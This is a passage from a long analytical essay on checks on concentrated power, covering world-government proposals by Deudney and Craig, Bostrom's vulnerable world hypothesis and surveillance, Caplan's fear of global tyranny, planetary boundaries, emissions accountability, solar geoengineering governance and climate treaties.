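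The measured American decline could have been larger, because V-Dem scores the quality of elections only in election years and its 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote. Staffan Lindberg, who edited the report, called the 2026 midterm elections "a critical test" in a V-Dem press release. Those elections took place in November, and experts will first score them in the 2026 data.

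## The argument over a world authority, from 2007

When checks weaken inside one country, as they did in the United States in 2025, people can still move abroad, investors can take their money out, and foreign governments can shelter exiles. Under a world authority, there would be no country outside its control. Yet some dangers seem to require such an authority, because a single state that hides bombs or burns coal without limit can undo the restraint of all the others. It would be the largest concentration of power in history, and no outsider could check it.

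In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the international relations scholar Campbell Craig reported that the idea was returning to the mainstream of his field after a long absence. A book published in 2007 had already proposed a solution to the dilemma.

### Neither anarchy nor hierarchy

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that people need protection both from anarchy, in which nobody has the authority to stop armed groups from attacking one another, and from hierarchy, in which a single ruler can attack everybody else. Hobbes accepted the second danger to escape the first. Deudney looked for arrangements that avoid both and called them "negarchy", meaning order that comes from parties restraining one another. His main example was the early United States, which bound its states together closely enough to prevent wars between them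 until 1861 without putting a single ruler over them.

In Deudney's theory, the size of the area that needs such an arrangement depends on how much damage people can do to one another and from how far away. States have grown over the centuries to keep up with weapons. In the Second World War, industrial armies overwhelmed countries the size of France, and only continent-sized states could protect themselves. Thermonuclear missiles then made even those states too small to do so. Because a war could now destroy everyone, Deudney concluded that anarchy has become intolerable across the whole planet.

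The theory describes what security requires better than it predicts what governments do. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, so the number of states rose even as weapons became too powerful for separate states to protect their people from. Deudney offered an explanation in a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*. In the past, states formed when one group conquered its neighbours or when several groups united against an outside enemy. Humanity as a whole has no outside enemy, and the nuclear weapons that make unification necessary also make it very hard to conquer a rival, though easy to destroy one.

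He therefore proposed government without a state, in which countries would accept increasingly strong restraints on one another while they cut their arsenals and made the remaining weapons slower to use. One measure, as his interviewer Luis Cabrera described it, would give a global agency part of the launch codes. A country would keep its missiles but could not fire them until the agency released its part, and the agency would do so only under certain conditions. The American president, who now has sole authority over the country's weapons, would then need outside consent to use them.

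Deudney also argued that a world government need not be tyrannical. States built large armies and secretive governments mostly to deal with other states. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out the large armies and secrecy that make ordinary states dangerous to their own people.

He was not hopeful that governments would do any of this. He had once expected the use of a nuclear weapon to shock them into reform, but by 2016 he thought it might set off another arms race and further attacks. Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, complained that the book was unclear about how to reach world government, and asked how anyone would persuade the nuclear states to give up their weapons without a good deal of violence.

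### Craig's case for a real state

Craig agreed with Deudney that nuclear weapons and independent states cannot safely coexist for ever. Both rejected the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that nuclear weapons keep the peace because nobody dares to start a war. But in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig argued that mutual restraint would fail and that only a true world state would work. Following the political scientist Alexander Wendt, he defined a world state as one that has a monopoly of force its subjects regard as legitimate, can make and enforce law over all of them, and can act as a unit. Craig concentrated on the monopoly, because any country that kept nuclear weapons could defy the world government, which would then have to give way or risk a nuclear war.

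Bombs are small and easy to hide, so a regime of mutual restraint would always leave some doubt about whether everybody had disarmed. In 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99% guarantee against cheating was not good enough. If inspectors could be 99% sure that each of today's nine nuclear states had disarmed, there would still be about a 9% chance that at least one had kept a bomb (1 − 0.99^9). In a disarmed world, the owner of a few bombs could threaten everyone else. Craig reasoned that an agency able to remove that doubt would need so much power to search and punish that it would be a hierarchy anyway.

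Craig also asked who would run a world authority. Deudney and John Ikenberry had called in 2012 for the United States to use its influence to spread liberal democracy through global institutions. Craig predicted that China and Russia would see an arms control regime built on those lines as American rule, just as Stalin had seen the Baruch Plan. The United States could wait for them to become liberal, which might never happen, or try to gain enough nuclear superiority to force them to submit. Trying to force them would risk the war that the scheme is meant to prevent, and would end in a world state run from Washington.

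This is a strong objection to an American-led order, but it applies at least as strongly to Craig's own proposal. He wanted the great powers to compromise and create a state that holds all the weapons, and to look for ways to keep it from becoming tyrannical. If Stalin would not trust an inspection agency he did not control, he had far more reason to fear a world state outside his control. Craig thought American predominance offered an opportunity for such a bargain, although by his own account it made the other powers suspicious. When Trump, Putin and Xi met in November 2026, they would not commit even to talks on limiting weapons.

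Deudney's approach has the practical advantage that partial steps help. A treaty that removes half the warheads, or a rule that adds an hour before launch, reduces the danger even if nothing follows. But on Craig's reasoning, a world state with an almost complete monopoly would still face a nuclear rival.

### Bostrom's urn

Both men were writing about a weapon that already exists and that only governments can afford. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if a later invention were as destructive and much easier to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

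In his main thought experiment, physicists in the 1930s find a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments cannot keep the method secret, because any clever student would eventually rediscover it, and they cannot collect all the glass. Some people destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen. Real nuclear bombs turned out to be far harder to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

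The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop every small group from committing a crime, no institution can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than ten years.

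| Type | Who does the damage | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few destructive individuals | Nuclear bombs that anybody can make | Very effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states that gain by acting first | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out | A global body that can bind states |
| 2b | Vast numbers of people, each doing slight harm | Warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | A global body that makes every state regulate |
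| 0 | Nobody on purpose | An experiment that turns the Earth into a different kind of matter | More caution before trying |

The table separates cases that a general rule about "powerful technology" would treat as one. An arms race concerns concentrated power, and warming concerns aggregate power. With easy bombs, power is so dispersed that everybody can destroy a city. A 1954 American bomb test resembled the accidental type. Scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute.

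Bostrom finds most gentler remedies too weak, at least as general solutions. For instance, he estimates that if better mental health care and less extremism halved the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, the risk from easy weapons might fall by only 5 or 10%. This is because nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be. If it might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion, that range contains about 13 doublings. If each is equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents disaster in only about one case in 13, or 8%.

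### Eight billion people under watch

Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need both much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings as they came in, and officers would step in if somebody seemed to be preparing an attack. He estimates that this would cost $140 a year per person, less than 1% of world output. A single country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, could leave everyone else exposed, so a global body might have to compel it.

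This would give the watchers power over many innocent people. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Software that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would flag 8 million, or 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom suggests that after losing a few cities the public might support locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter. That ratio would require a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 and would still put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

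He does not recommend this outright. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers no overall judgement on surveillance or world government, since he sets aside most of the arguments against them. He warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology captured it, the new rulers might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. He also accepts that a surveillance system built only for emergencies would be "turnkey totalitarianism" that anyone who gained control of it could activate.

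He argues against waiting for the danger to appear because the warning might come only days or hours ahead, while the system would take years to build. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic. But governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency, and a standby system would tempt every government that inherited it to use it.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls of this kind but still rejects worldwide state surveillance as a remedy. Bostrom's own discussion gives one reason. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. Better policing at home, without a way to settle disputes between states, could therefore reduce the danger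 from individuals but increase the danger from states.

### Why tyrannies have ended

The American economist Bryan Caplan had already described the worst outcome in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He asked why the most extreme dictatorships of the twentieth century did not last longer. He ruled out poverty and popular revolt, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions of their subjects were starving, and both ruled until they died. He argued that the regimes softened because later leaders changed them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng moved China towards markets, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms.

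Caplan thought these successors lost faith largely because they could see the outside world. Senior officials knew better than anyone that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by closing its borders, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls so far behind that foreigners may be able to overthrow it at little risk. A world dictatorship could stagnate safely, because there would be no other countries to fall behind or be compared with. Caplan also feared technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that detect secret doubters in the ruling party, or medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely.

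Ilya Somin, an American law professor, made the same case on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. He argued that a global tyranny would have no rival to overthrow it or show its subjects an alternative, so it could last longer and be more oppressive than any before it.

The evidence for this account is thin, because Caplan relied mainly on the Soviet Union and China, and North Korea fits it only partly. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, beside a rich and free South Korea that shares its language. Closing the country has helped keep the regime in power for more than seventy years, and its nuclear weapons now make foreign intervention dangerous, however far behind the economy falls. The example of other countries seems to weaken some tyrannies but not others. A world tyranny would not face even this unreliable pressure, and its subjects would have nowhere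 to escape to.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. Together, the 5% and 25% figures imply that the chance of getting a single world government is no more than 20%, which does not fit well with his statement that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries.

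Even so, his numbers are useful for comparing his fear with Bostrom's. Suppose that permanent tyranny and a devastated civilisation are equally bad, and that a world authority would prevent four out of five technological disasters. By Caplan's figures, uniting the world raises the risk of tyranny by about 25 percentage points. The authority would then be worth having only if the chance of disaster without it, over the same period, were above 31% (24.9 ÷ 0.8). If that chance were 10%, the authority would lower the risk of disaster by 8 points and raise the risk of tyranny by 25. On these assumptions, someone could accept a world authority if they believe Bostrom's hypothesis is probably true, but should reject it if they think the hypothesis merely possible.

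Caplan admitted that if humanity were really doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he objected that people have often wrongly believed in such dooms. In a 2008 Econlib post, he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility of campaigns against global warming or asteroids ending in tyranny.

Bostrom told Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become. Bostrom also thought that one country might unite the world by force after a breakthrough in a field such as nanotechnology or AI. Caplan doubted that anyone could keep such an invention to themselves long enough to do so.

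The sociologist James Hughes thought the people who study these catastrophes were too ready to fear government. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) replied to a colleague's warning about the risks of government that "there are also risks of anarchy". That is true, but anarchy may be easier to correct. Countries living in anarchy can still agree on a treaty later if they survive, while the subjects of a permanent tyranny could not vote to end it.

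### The case for many powers

Those who want to keep power dispersed among nation states have practical reasons. Separate governments are less likely to all make the same mistake. They also have to treat people well enough to keep taxpayers and investors, and they can learn from one another which policies work. These advantages disappear if every government follows the same orders.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, developed the argument in *Balance of Power*, a December 2025 essay. He feared large governments, large companies and mobs, but did not want to lose what strong institutions can achieve. Economies of scale tend to widen the lead of the strong. In the past, large organisations were held back because they were clumsy and their ideas leaked to smaller rivals. Buterin thought automation and proprietary technology are weakening both limits, because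 a company can now run a vast operation with few people and sell a product that its buyers cannot inspect or alter.

A small difference in growth rates can widen a gap substantially over time. If one organisation has twice the resources of another and grows by 6% a year while the other grows by 4%, it will be more than five times as large after fifty years. If the smaller one can copy enough to grow equally fast, the ratio stays at two. Buterin therefore wanted deliberate efforts to spread technology, including rules that make products work with those of competitors.

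The difficulty is that dangerous technology spreads too. In Bostrom's hypothetical world where bombs are easy to make, spreading knowledge evenly would be disastrous. In response, Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that favour defenders, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, so that many powers can coexist without any being able to destroy the rest. He calls this "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, among other things.

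Bostrom also wants protective inventions to come before the destructive ones they guard against, but he doubts that this will be enough where defence is much harder than attack. The two men therefore disagree mostly about how often defence is that much harder, which depends on the threat. Filters and vaccines can help protect against many germs, but after eighty years there is still no reliable defence against a large missile attack. Defence does not help against the combined harm from billions of exhaust pipes, which grows with their number, as the damage done by Hardin's herdsmen did.

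### Checks with nobody outside

Supporters of a limited world authority usually propose to restrain it by limiting what it may do, letting members leave, setting an expiry date or dividing control of it among several parties. All four methods have at times restrained smaller powers, but in most of those cases an outside party was able to help.

A narrow remit seems the easiest limit to write down. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to prevent the worst disasters, and doesn't justify a world body running schools or setting taxes. How narrow the remit can be depends less on the size of the danger than on how many people the authority has to watch. The ozone treaty needed governments to control a few dozen factories. Controlling nuclear weapons means watching mines, enrichment plants and reactors. Controlling a bomb made from glass and batteries would mean watching everybody, and an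 authority that did that would not have a narrow remit in any useful sense.

An authority's remit also tends to grow. Caplan argued that a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because energy, farming and transport all affect the environment. The ozone treaty's institutions have taken on new chemicals without becoming a government, but they have no police and depend on member states for money and enforcement. Craig's world state would hold every nuclear weapon, so it could threaten anyone over any subject, whatever its charter allowed. With no outside rivals, a world authority will keep to a narrow remit only if it needs its members' cooperation to act.

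Rights of exit would be the weakest check on a world authority. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" against it. Member states could still have a right to withdraw, and any that left would be outside the authority's control. But this right is least acceptable where the authority is most necessary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice, and North Korea used this clause while developing nuclear weapons. If the founders of a nuclear authority left out such a clause, they would close this loophole but also prevent members from leaving an authority that harmed them.

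When a power has an expiry date, its supporters have to find the votes to renew it. In 2019, opponents in Congress had to find the votes to end the president's emergency, and they didn't have enough. An expiry date is useful even without an outsider to enforce it, but it works only if officials and soldiers stop obeying when the power expires. Roman dictators resigned on time as long as they had no personal armies. Only death ended the rule of Stalin and Mao, which is why Caplan worried about medicine that could postpone it. Expiry dates can also be dangerous when they end a safeguard, as the lapse of New START showed.

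A physical expiry would be harder to ignore than a legal one. Modern nuclear warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every twelve years, so their owners have to replace it regularly. If a world authority held the warheads and its members made the tritium, the members could slowly disarm it by withholding new tritium. The authority would have a strong reason to build its own tritium plant, and the members would have to be able to stop it.

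Split keys have the best chance of surviving. Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system would show each official only the information needed and would work only if several independent parties gave permission. Deudney's shared launch codes also rely on shared permission. Suppose seven bodies each hold part of a key, and each has a 10% chance of joining a plot to misuse it and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency.

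| Consents needed, out of seven | Chance that a plot gets enough | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 52% |

Requiring four or five consents protects well against both errors, but, as with the thousand governors, only if the seven bodies decide independently. If there is a 2% chance that one political movement takes over all seven, the risk of misuse under the five-consent rule rises from 0.02% to about 2%. Adding more bodies does not reduce that risk if the same movement would take them over too.

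In a world with rival states, a keyholder who refuses to turn the key can flee or appeal to another government. Under a world authority, keyholders' independence has to come from resources they control themselves, such as territory, police and taxes. Members with those resources could resist the authority, which would make it closer to Deudney's union than to Craig's state, but they might also be able to hide a bomb.

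## Planetary limits and who answers for crossing them, from 2009

Split keys can restrain an authority because each keyholder can refuse, but no one has that kind of veto when the danger comes from billions of chimneys and exhaust pipes. Scientists worried about this kind of danger have mostly started by estimating how much pressure the planet can take, and have left open who must obey the limit.

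### How scientists place a boundary

Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009), in *Planetary Boundaries*, named nine processes, including climate, fresh water and the diversity of species, that have kept the Earth fairly stable for the past 10,000 years, when people developed farming and cities. For each process they looked for a natural tipping point, a level beyond which the system changes abruptly. Because nobody knows exactly where the tipping points lie, they chose a boundary for each process at the lower end of the uncertain range. They acknowledged that the right distance from a tipping point depends on how much risk people are willing to take, which science can't settle.

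The researchers started with evidence from ancient climates, which suggested that the Earth was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide (CO2) fell to about 450 parts per million (ppm) of the air, give or take 100. Some of the great ice sheets might therefore start to disappear at any level between 350 and 550 ppm, with the risk rising across that range, so the researchers set the CO2 boundary at 350 ppm.

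Temperature gives another way to judge that choice. Each doubling of CO2 adds roughly the same amount of warming, so the eventual warming is the warming per doubling × log₂(CO2 level ÷ 278), where 278 ppm is the pre-industrial level. Rockström and colleagues cited about 3°C per doubling from fast responses alone, such as changes in clouds and sea ice, and about 6°C with slow responses included, such as shrinking ice sheets.

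| CO2 level | Eventual warming, fast responses only | Eventual warming, slow responses included |
|---|---|---|
| 350 ppm (the boundary) | 1.0°C | 2.0°C |
| 428 ppm (2026) | 1.9°C | 3.7°C |
| 450 ppm (middle of the range) | 2.1°C | 4.2°C |
| 550 ppm (top of the range) | 3.0°C | 5.9°C |

The last column is much less certain than the one before it, and the extra warming would take many centuries to occur. But it explains why a group that wanted to avoid 2°C of warming even in the long run would choose 350 ppm.

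The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects an atmospheric CO2 concentration of 427.7 ppm for this year. The excess over the 350 ppm boundary is now larger than the rise the boundary allows above the pre-industrial level. The concentration passed 350 ppm in about 1988, two decades before the boundary was proposed, so the boundary has never worked as a ceiling and is at best a level to return to.

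### From three to seven

In 2009 the group judged that humanity had crossed three boundaries, for climate, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. The count rose to four in 2015 and six in 2023, according to the German broadcaster DW. The *Planetary Health Check* (2026), the latest annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, puts it at seven. Only ozone depletion and airborne particles remain within their limits. Pressure is still growing on all seven crossed boundaries, according to the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Erde am Limit* (2026).

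The planet has deteriorated since 2009, but the count of crossed boundaries exaggerates how fast. In 2009 the group had numbers for only seven of the nine processes, and it could not yet say whether chemical pollution was over its limit. The latest crossing, for ocean acidification, came in 2025. Scientists track acidification through the seawater's saturation with aragonite, a mineral that corals and many shellfish need. The 2009 boundary set a minimum of 2.75, which is 80% of the pre-industrial value of 3.44. Globaia's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an interactive guide to the assessment, gives the current value as 2.85, which would still have been safe under the 2009 boundary. The newer assessments use a higher pre-industrial value, which raises the minimum to just above the current reading. The oceans are becoming more acidic, but the date of the crossing depends on that revision.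 Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) warns that a reading can change because the science has changed.

A more basic objection is that several of the nine processes may have no global tipping point. In 2012 Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued this for six of them, including land use and fresh water, where the damage is mostly local. Draining a river in Spain does not make one in Brazil more likely to run dry. Rockström and colleagues had admitted that they knew of no global tipping point for several processes, but defended those boundaries by arguing that many local collapses add up. In 2018 the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm called the boundary for biodiversity implausible science. In a 2020 analysis that supported the critics, Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues pooled more than 4,000 field experiments and rarely found a level of pressure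 at which ecosystems suddenly responded much more strongly.

William Schlesinger, an American biogeochemist, worried in 2009 that people would treat a limit as permission to use up all the room below it. If damage rises steadily, a boundary at 15% cropland makes 14% look harmless when it is nearly as bad. Defenders can reply that speed limits have the same defect and still save lives. That seems right for CO2, where the evidence of tipping points in the ice sheets is fairly strong. The reply is weaker for nitrogen, whose boundary nearly doubled from 35 to 62 million tonnes a year between the 2009 and 2015 versions, and a farmer told to use less fertiliser might reasonably ask why.

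The acceptable level of risk was also chosen by very few people. All 29 scientists who wrote the 2009 paper worked in Europe, the United States or Australia.

### Heinberg's two kinds of power

Richard Heinberg, an American writer on energy, extended the idea of limits from what nature can tolerate to power itself. In his 2021 article for Common Dreams, he defined physical power as the rate at which something transfers or uses energy, and social power as the ability to influence what other people think and do. A gigawatt can supply a small city through power lines or, released by a wildfire, burn it down in a few hours. Heinberg argued that both kinds of power need checks and balances, and this led him to see climate change as the result of too much physical power. He wrote that nearly everything people buy depends on "a little fire somewhere".

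He noticed that people apply this rule selectively. They complain about the power of billionaires and politicians but rarely ask whether their own power, such as the use of a car or a heated house, is excessive. In the Post Carbon Institute's *Optimum Power*, a chapter of his book *Power*, he put humanity's total at about 2 × 10¹³ watts. That is about 2,400 watts for each of 8.2 billion people, or about 24 times the roughly 100 watts a resting human body uses. The average American uses about 90 times as much as a resting body.

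Heinberg draws his evidence that limits are possible from nature and older societies. Bodies regulate their own temperature, and foxes and hunger keep vole numbers down. The Bayaka of the Congo put cones of leaves on paths into parts of the forest where hunting had gone badly, so other hunters would stay away and the animals could recover. He proposed an "optimum power principle", by which living systems give up some power now to keep power for longer.

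These examples show self-regulation, which is different from a check. Vole numbers are limited mostly by starvation and predators, not by any agreement to have fewer young. The Bayaka markers are closer to what human societies need, but they worked among people who knew one another, as Ostrom's village rules did. Heinberg wanted to tax wealth and to ration energy, for everyone in rich countries and only for the richest in poor ones. Governments would have to enforce both measures. He recognized that a movement to reduce power would have to gain an immense amount of it, win elections and take over institutions, and that its leaders would then have to give that power up. Few of the rulers in this history have done so willingly.

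### Kemp's answer, and the word "humanity"

Luke Kemp, a researcher on global catastrophes at Cambridge, would object to the phrase "humanity's power". In *Goliath's Curse* (2025) he uses "Goliath" for a set of hierarchies in which some people dominate others and control their labour and energy. For most of human history, he argues, people lived in fairly equal bands and brought down anyone who tried to rule them. Goliaths arose where a few could seize a resource that was easy to see, store and steal, such as grain, where they controlled the weapons, and where their victims had nowhere else to go. On this account, a small number of states, armies and companies built the things that now threaten everyone, often in secret, and most people never had a say. His remedies, such as citizens' assemblies and a cap on personal wealth, are meant to reduce inequality between people.

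Others had made a similar complaint about the word "Anthropocene", a name for an age in which humans dominate the Earth. In 2014 the Swedish scholars Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg pointed out that a few British manufacturers, not humanity as a whole, chose steam power, partly because it let them put their mills where workers were plentiful.

Whether Kemp is right about the climate depends a good deal on how one counts emissions. When an American driver burns petrol made from Saudi oil, the same tonne of CO2 is attributed to the United States in one set of accounts, to Saudi Aramco in another and to the driver in a third.

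| Counted by | What the figures show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | China produces 32% of fossil CO2 emissions | China makes many goods for buyers abroad |
| Fuel producer | 32 companies account for half of fossil CO2 emissions in 2024 | Customers release most of this CO2 when they burn the fuel |
| Income | The richest 1% caused 20% of warming since 1990 | Nobody measures personal emissions, so researchers estimate them from income and spending |

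The first row comes from the Global Carbon Project and the second from Carbon Majors, a database run by the think tank InfluenceMap. The third comes from Oxfam's *Ultra-rich 0.1% produce more carbon pollution than nearly half of humanity* (2026). Oxfam also estimates that the richest 0.1%, about 8 million people, emit more than the poorest 3.5 billion. This implies that the average person in the richest group emits over 430 times as much as the average person in the poorest.

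The inequality is enormous, which makes it misleading to blame "humanity" as a whole, but it does not show that anybody controls the total. The richest 1% are some 80 million people who cannot act as a unit, and four-fifths of the warming since 1990 would have happened even if they had emitted nothing. The companies come closer to concentrated power. But if a company that supplies 4% of the world's oil shut its wells and rivals replaced half of the lost supply, world oil use would fall by only 2%. Most of the largest producers also belong to governments, so part of what looks like corporate power is state power.

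Kemp's case is stronger if the question is who can prevent a limit. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on the science for years. *Climate Plunder* (Dabi, Maitland and Nilsson Lewis, 2025) describes how rich investors and companies finance polluting industries, lobby against climate laws and sue governments that pass them. Even a firm that cannot lower the world's temperature may be able to stop a parliament from trying. This is a familiar kind of power over people, and the usual checks on it (disclosure, limits on donations, independent courts) fit it fairly well.

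### Who holds it, who can refuse, who can punish

The analogy between governments and humanity's power over nature can now be tested part by part. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, belongs in the comparison because a state might do it alone.

| | A national government | Warming from fossil fuels | One state's solar geoengineering |
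|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | A ruler or governing party | Nobody holds the total, though some hold large parts | The government that sends the aircraft |
| Who can refuse | Legislators, judges, soldiers, voters | Buyers, lenders and governments, each for their own part | Other states, by diplomacy or by force |
| Who can punish | Courts and voters | Some courts and trading partners | Other powerful states |

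The analogy with government fails most badly when people refuse to take part. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd may save a life immediately. A commuter who refuses to drive bears all the inconvenience but changes the climate by an amount nobody could detect. Even if Bangladesh refused to burn coal, it would still suffer the effects of coal burned elsewhere.

Lawsuits have gone somewhat further in holding polluters responsible. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose town lies below a swollen glacial lake, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He argued that RWE had caused just under half a percent of the world's industrial emissions and should pay the same share of the cost of flood protection, about €17,000. In May 2025 a court in Hamm dismissed his claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at only about 1%. But the judges held that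 a large emitter could in principle be liable for damage abroad. Under the kind of liability he sought, what a company owed would rise in proportion to its share of the harm.

Such bills have a limit that Shavell's analysis would predict, because the harm outlasts the people who cause it, and few of the companies responsible will still exist to pay. A study described in ntv's *Studie* (2026) found that emissions from the largest oil, gas, coal and cement companies will affect the climate for centuries.

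### When one state could set the temperature

Solar geoengineering would imitate the cooling effect of volcanic eruptions. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Wake Smith, who has studied the engineering, estimated in 2020 that aircraft could produce each degree of cooling for about $18 billion a year. Existing aircraft can't carry heavy loads high enough, so new ones would have to be designed, but several governments could afford them.

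The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem. Because cooling is cheap, the country that wants the most of it can impose that amount on everyone. Cutting emissions has the opposite problem, since each country wants the others to make the effort and the world does too little. Suppose five countries want 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2°C of cooling. If each may act alone, the country that wants 1.2°C sends up its aircraft and all five get that much.

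In 2015 Weitzman proposed that countries should vote instead, with the required majority depending on whether too much or too little cooling does more harm. Suppose each country loses three units for every degree of cooling beyond what it wants, and one unit for every degree it falls short. A little more cooling then reduces the combined loss only if more than three-quarters of the countries want it. Four of the five want at least 0.3°C, but only three want 0.6°C, so the vote stops at 0.3°C. The combined loss there is 2.7 units, compared with 9 at 1.2°C. As in Buchanan and Tullock's theory, the required majority rises with the harm of acting wrongly.

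Traditional checks on power fit well here, because the holder of power is identifiable and others could veto the decision. But the timing of the veto matters in a way it does not for most governments. If a country had masked a degree of warming for thirty years by spraying and its rivals then shot down its aircraft, most of that degree would return within a decade or two, far faster than emissions warm the planet. Stopping the abuse would itself cause a disaster. The safest check is one that works before the spraying starts, followed by a rule that any later reduction must be gradual.

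No such rule exists. Governments at a UN environment assembly in Nairobi in early 2024 could not agree even to set up an expert group on the subject. Private companies have meanwhile started work. Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up developing reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025.

### Pledges without penalties

Under the Paris Agreement, countries must report on the emissions targets they set themselves and submit stronger ones every five years. The compliance committee must act in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. Negotiators had reason to leave out penalties after the Kyoto Protocol, which required a rich country that missed its target to make up the shortfall later, plus 30%. Canada's emissions were far above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, and it never made up the shortfall.

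The pledges have probably helped. When governments adopted the agreement, the UN Environment Programme expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. In 2025 it expected about 2.8°C under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. Total CO2 emissions have grown by 0.3% a year in the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to the Global Carbon Project. But solar panels and batteries have also become far cheaper, and nobody can say with confidence how much of that the agreement caused. In 2026 fossil emissions should fall by 0.4%, partly because a war with Iran disrupted the oil supply. At the current rate, in less than four years the world will have emitted enough CO2 to pass 1.5°C of warming.

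Its weakness was visible at the annual UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, where the hosts proposed a general agreement, the "Antalya pact". According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several countries especially exposed to climate change rejected it because it made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or to more money for poorer countries. Writing for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). They say the EU threatened to walk out over fossil fuels when many developing countries were ready to accept a text they disliked. The two accounts agree on who rejected the pact but disagree about whether a weak agreement would have been better than none.

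Governments have never adopted voting rules for these conferences, so they decide by consensus, and any government can block a decision. The ozone treaty, by contrast, allows a two-thirds vote. In Antalya, governments also failed to agree on how to change this process.

A country faces few consequences for leaving the Paris Agreement. President Trump took the United States out for the second time on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month he had ordered officials to withdraw the country from 66 international bodies, including the 1992 climate convention that underlies the agreement and the scientific panel that advises governments on climate change. American emissions are still expected to fall by 1.3% this year, mainly because power stations burned less coal, which suggests that membership makes little difference to a single year's total. The withdrawal is more likely to do damage by reducing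 what other countries are willing to promise.

In 2026 the EU began applying its own penalty, which charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them. The charge resembles the ozone treaty's trade rules, except that the countries affected never agreed to it. Chatterjee and Kung list it among developing countries' grievances.

### What judges have said

Courts have had to rule on the argument that any one emitter's share is too small to matter. The Dutch government made this argument when Urgenda, an environmental group, sued to make it cut emissions faster. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected the argument and ordered a cut of at least 25% from the 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court could enforce this limit on the country's share of global emissions because it had authority over the government. Emissions fell by about 25% by the deadline,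 partly because of the pandemic.

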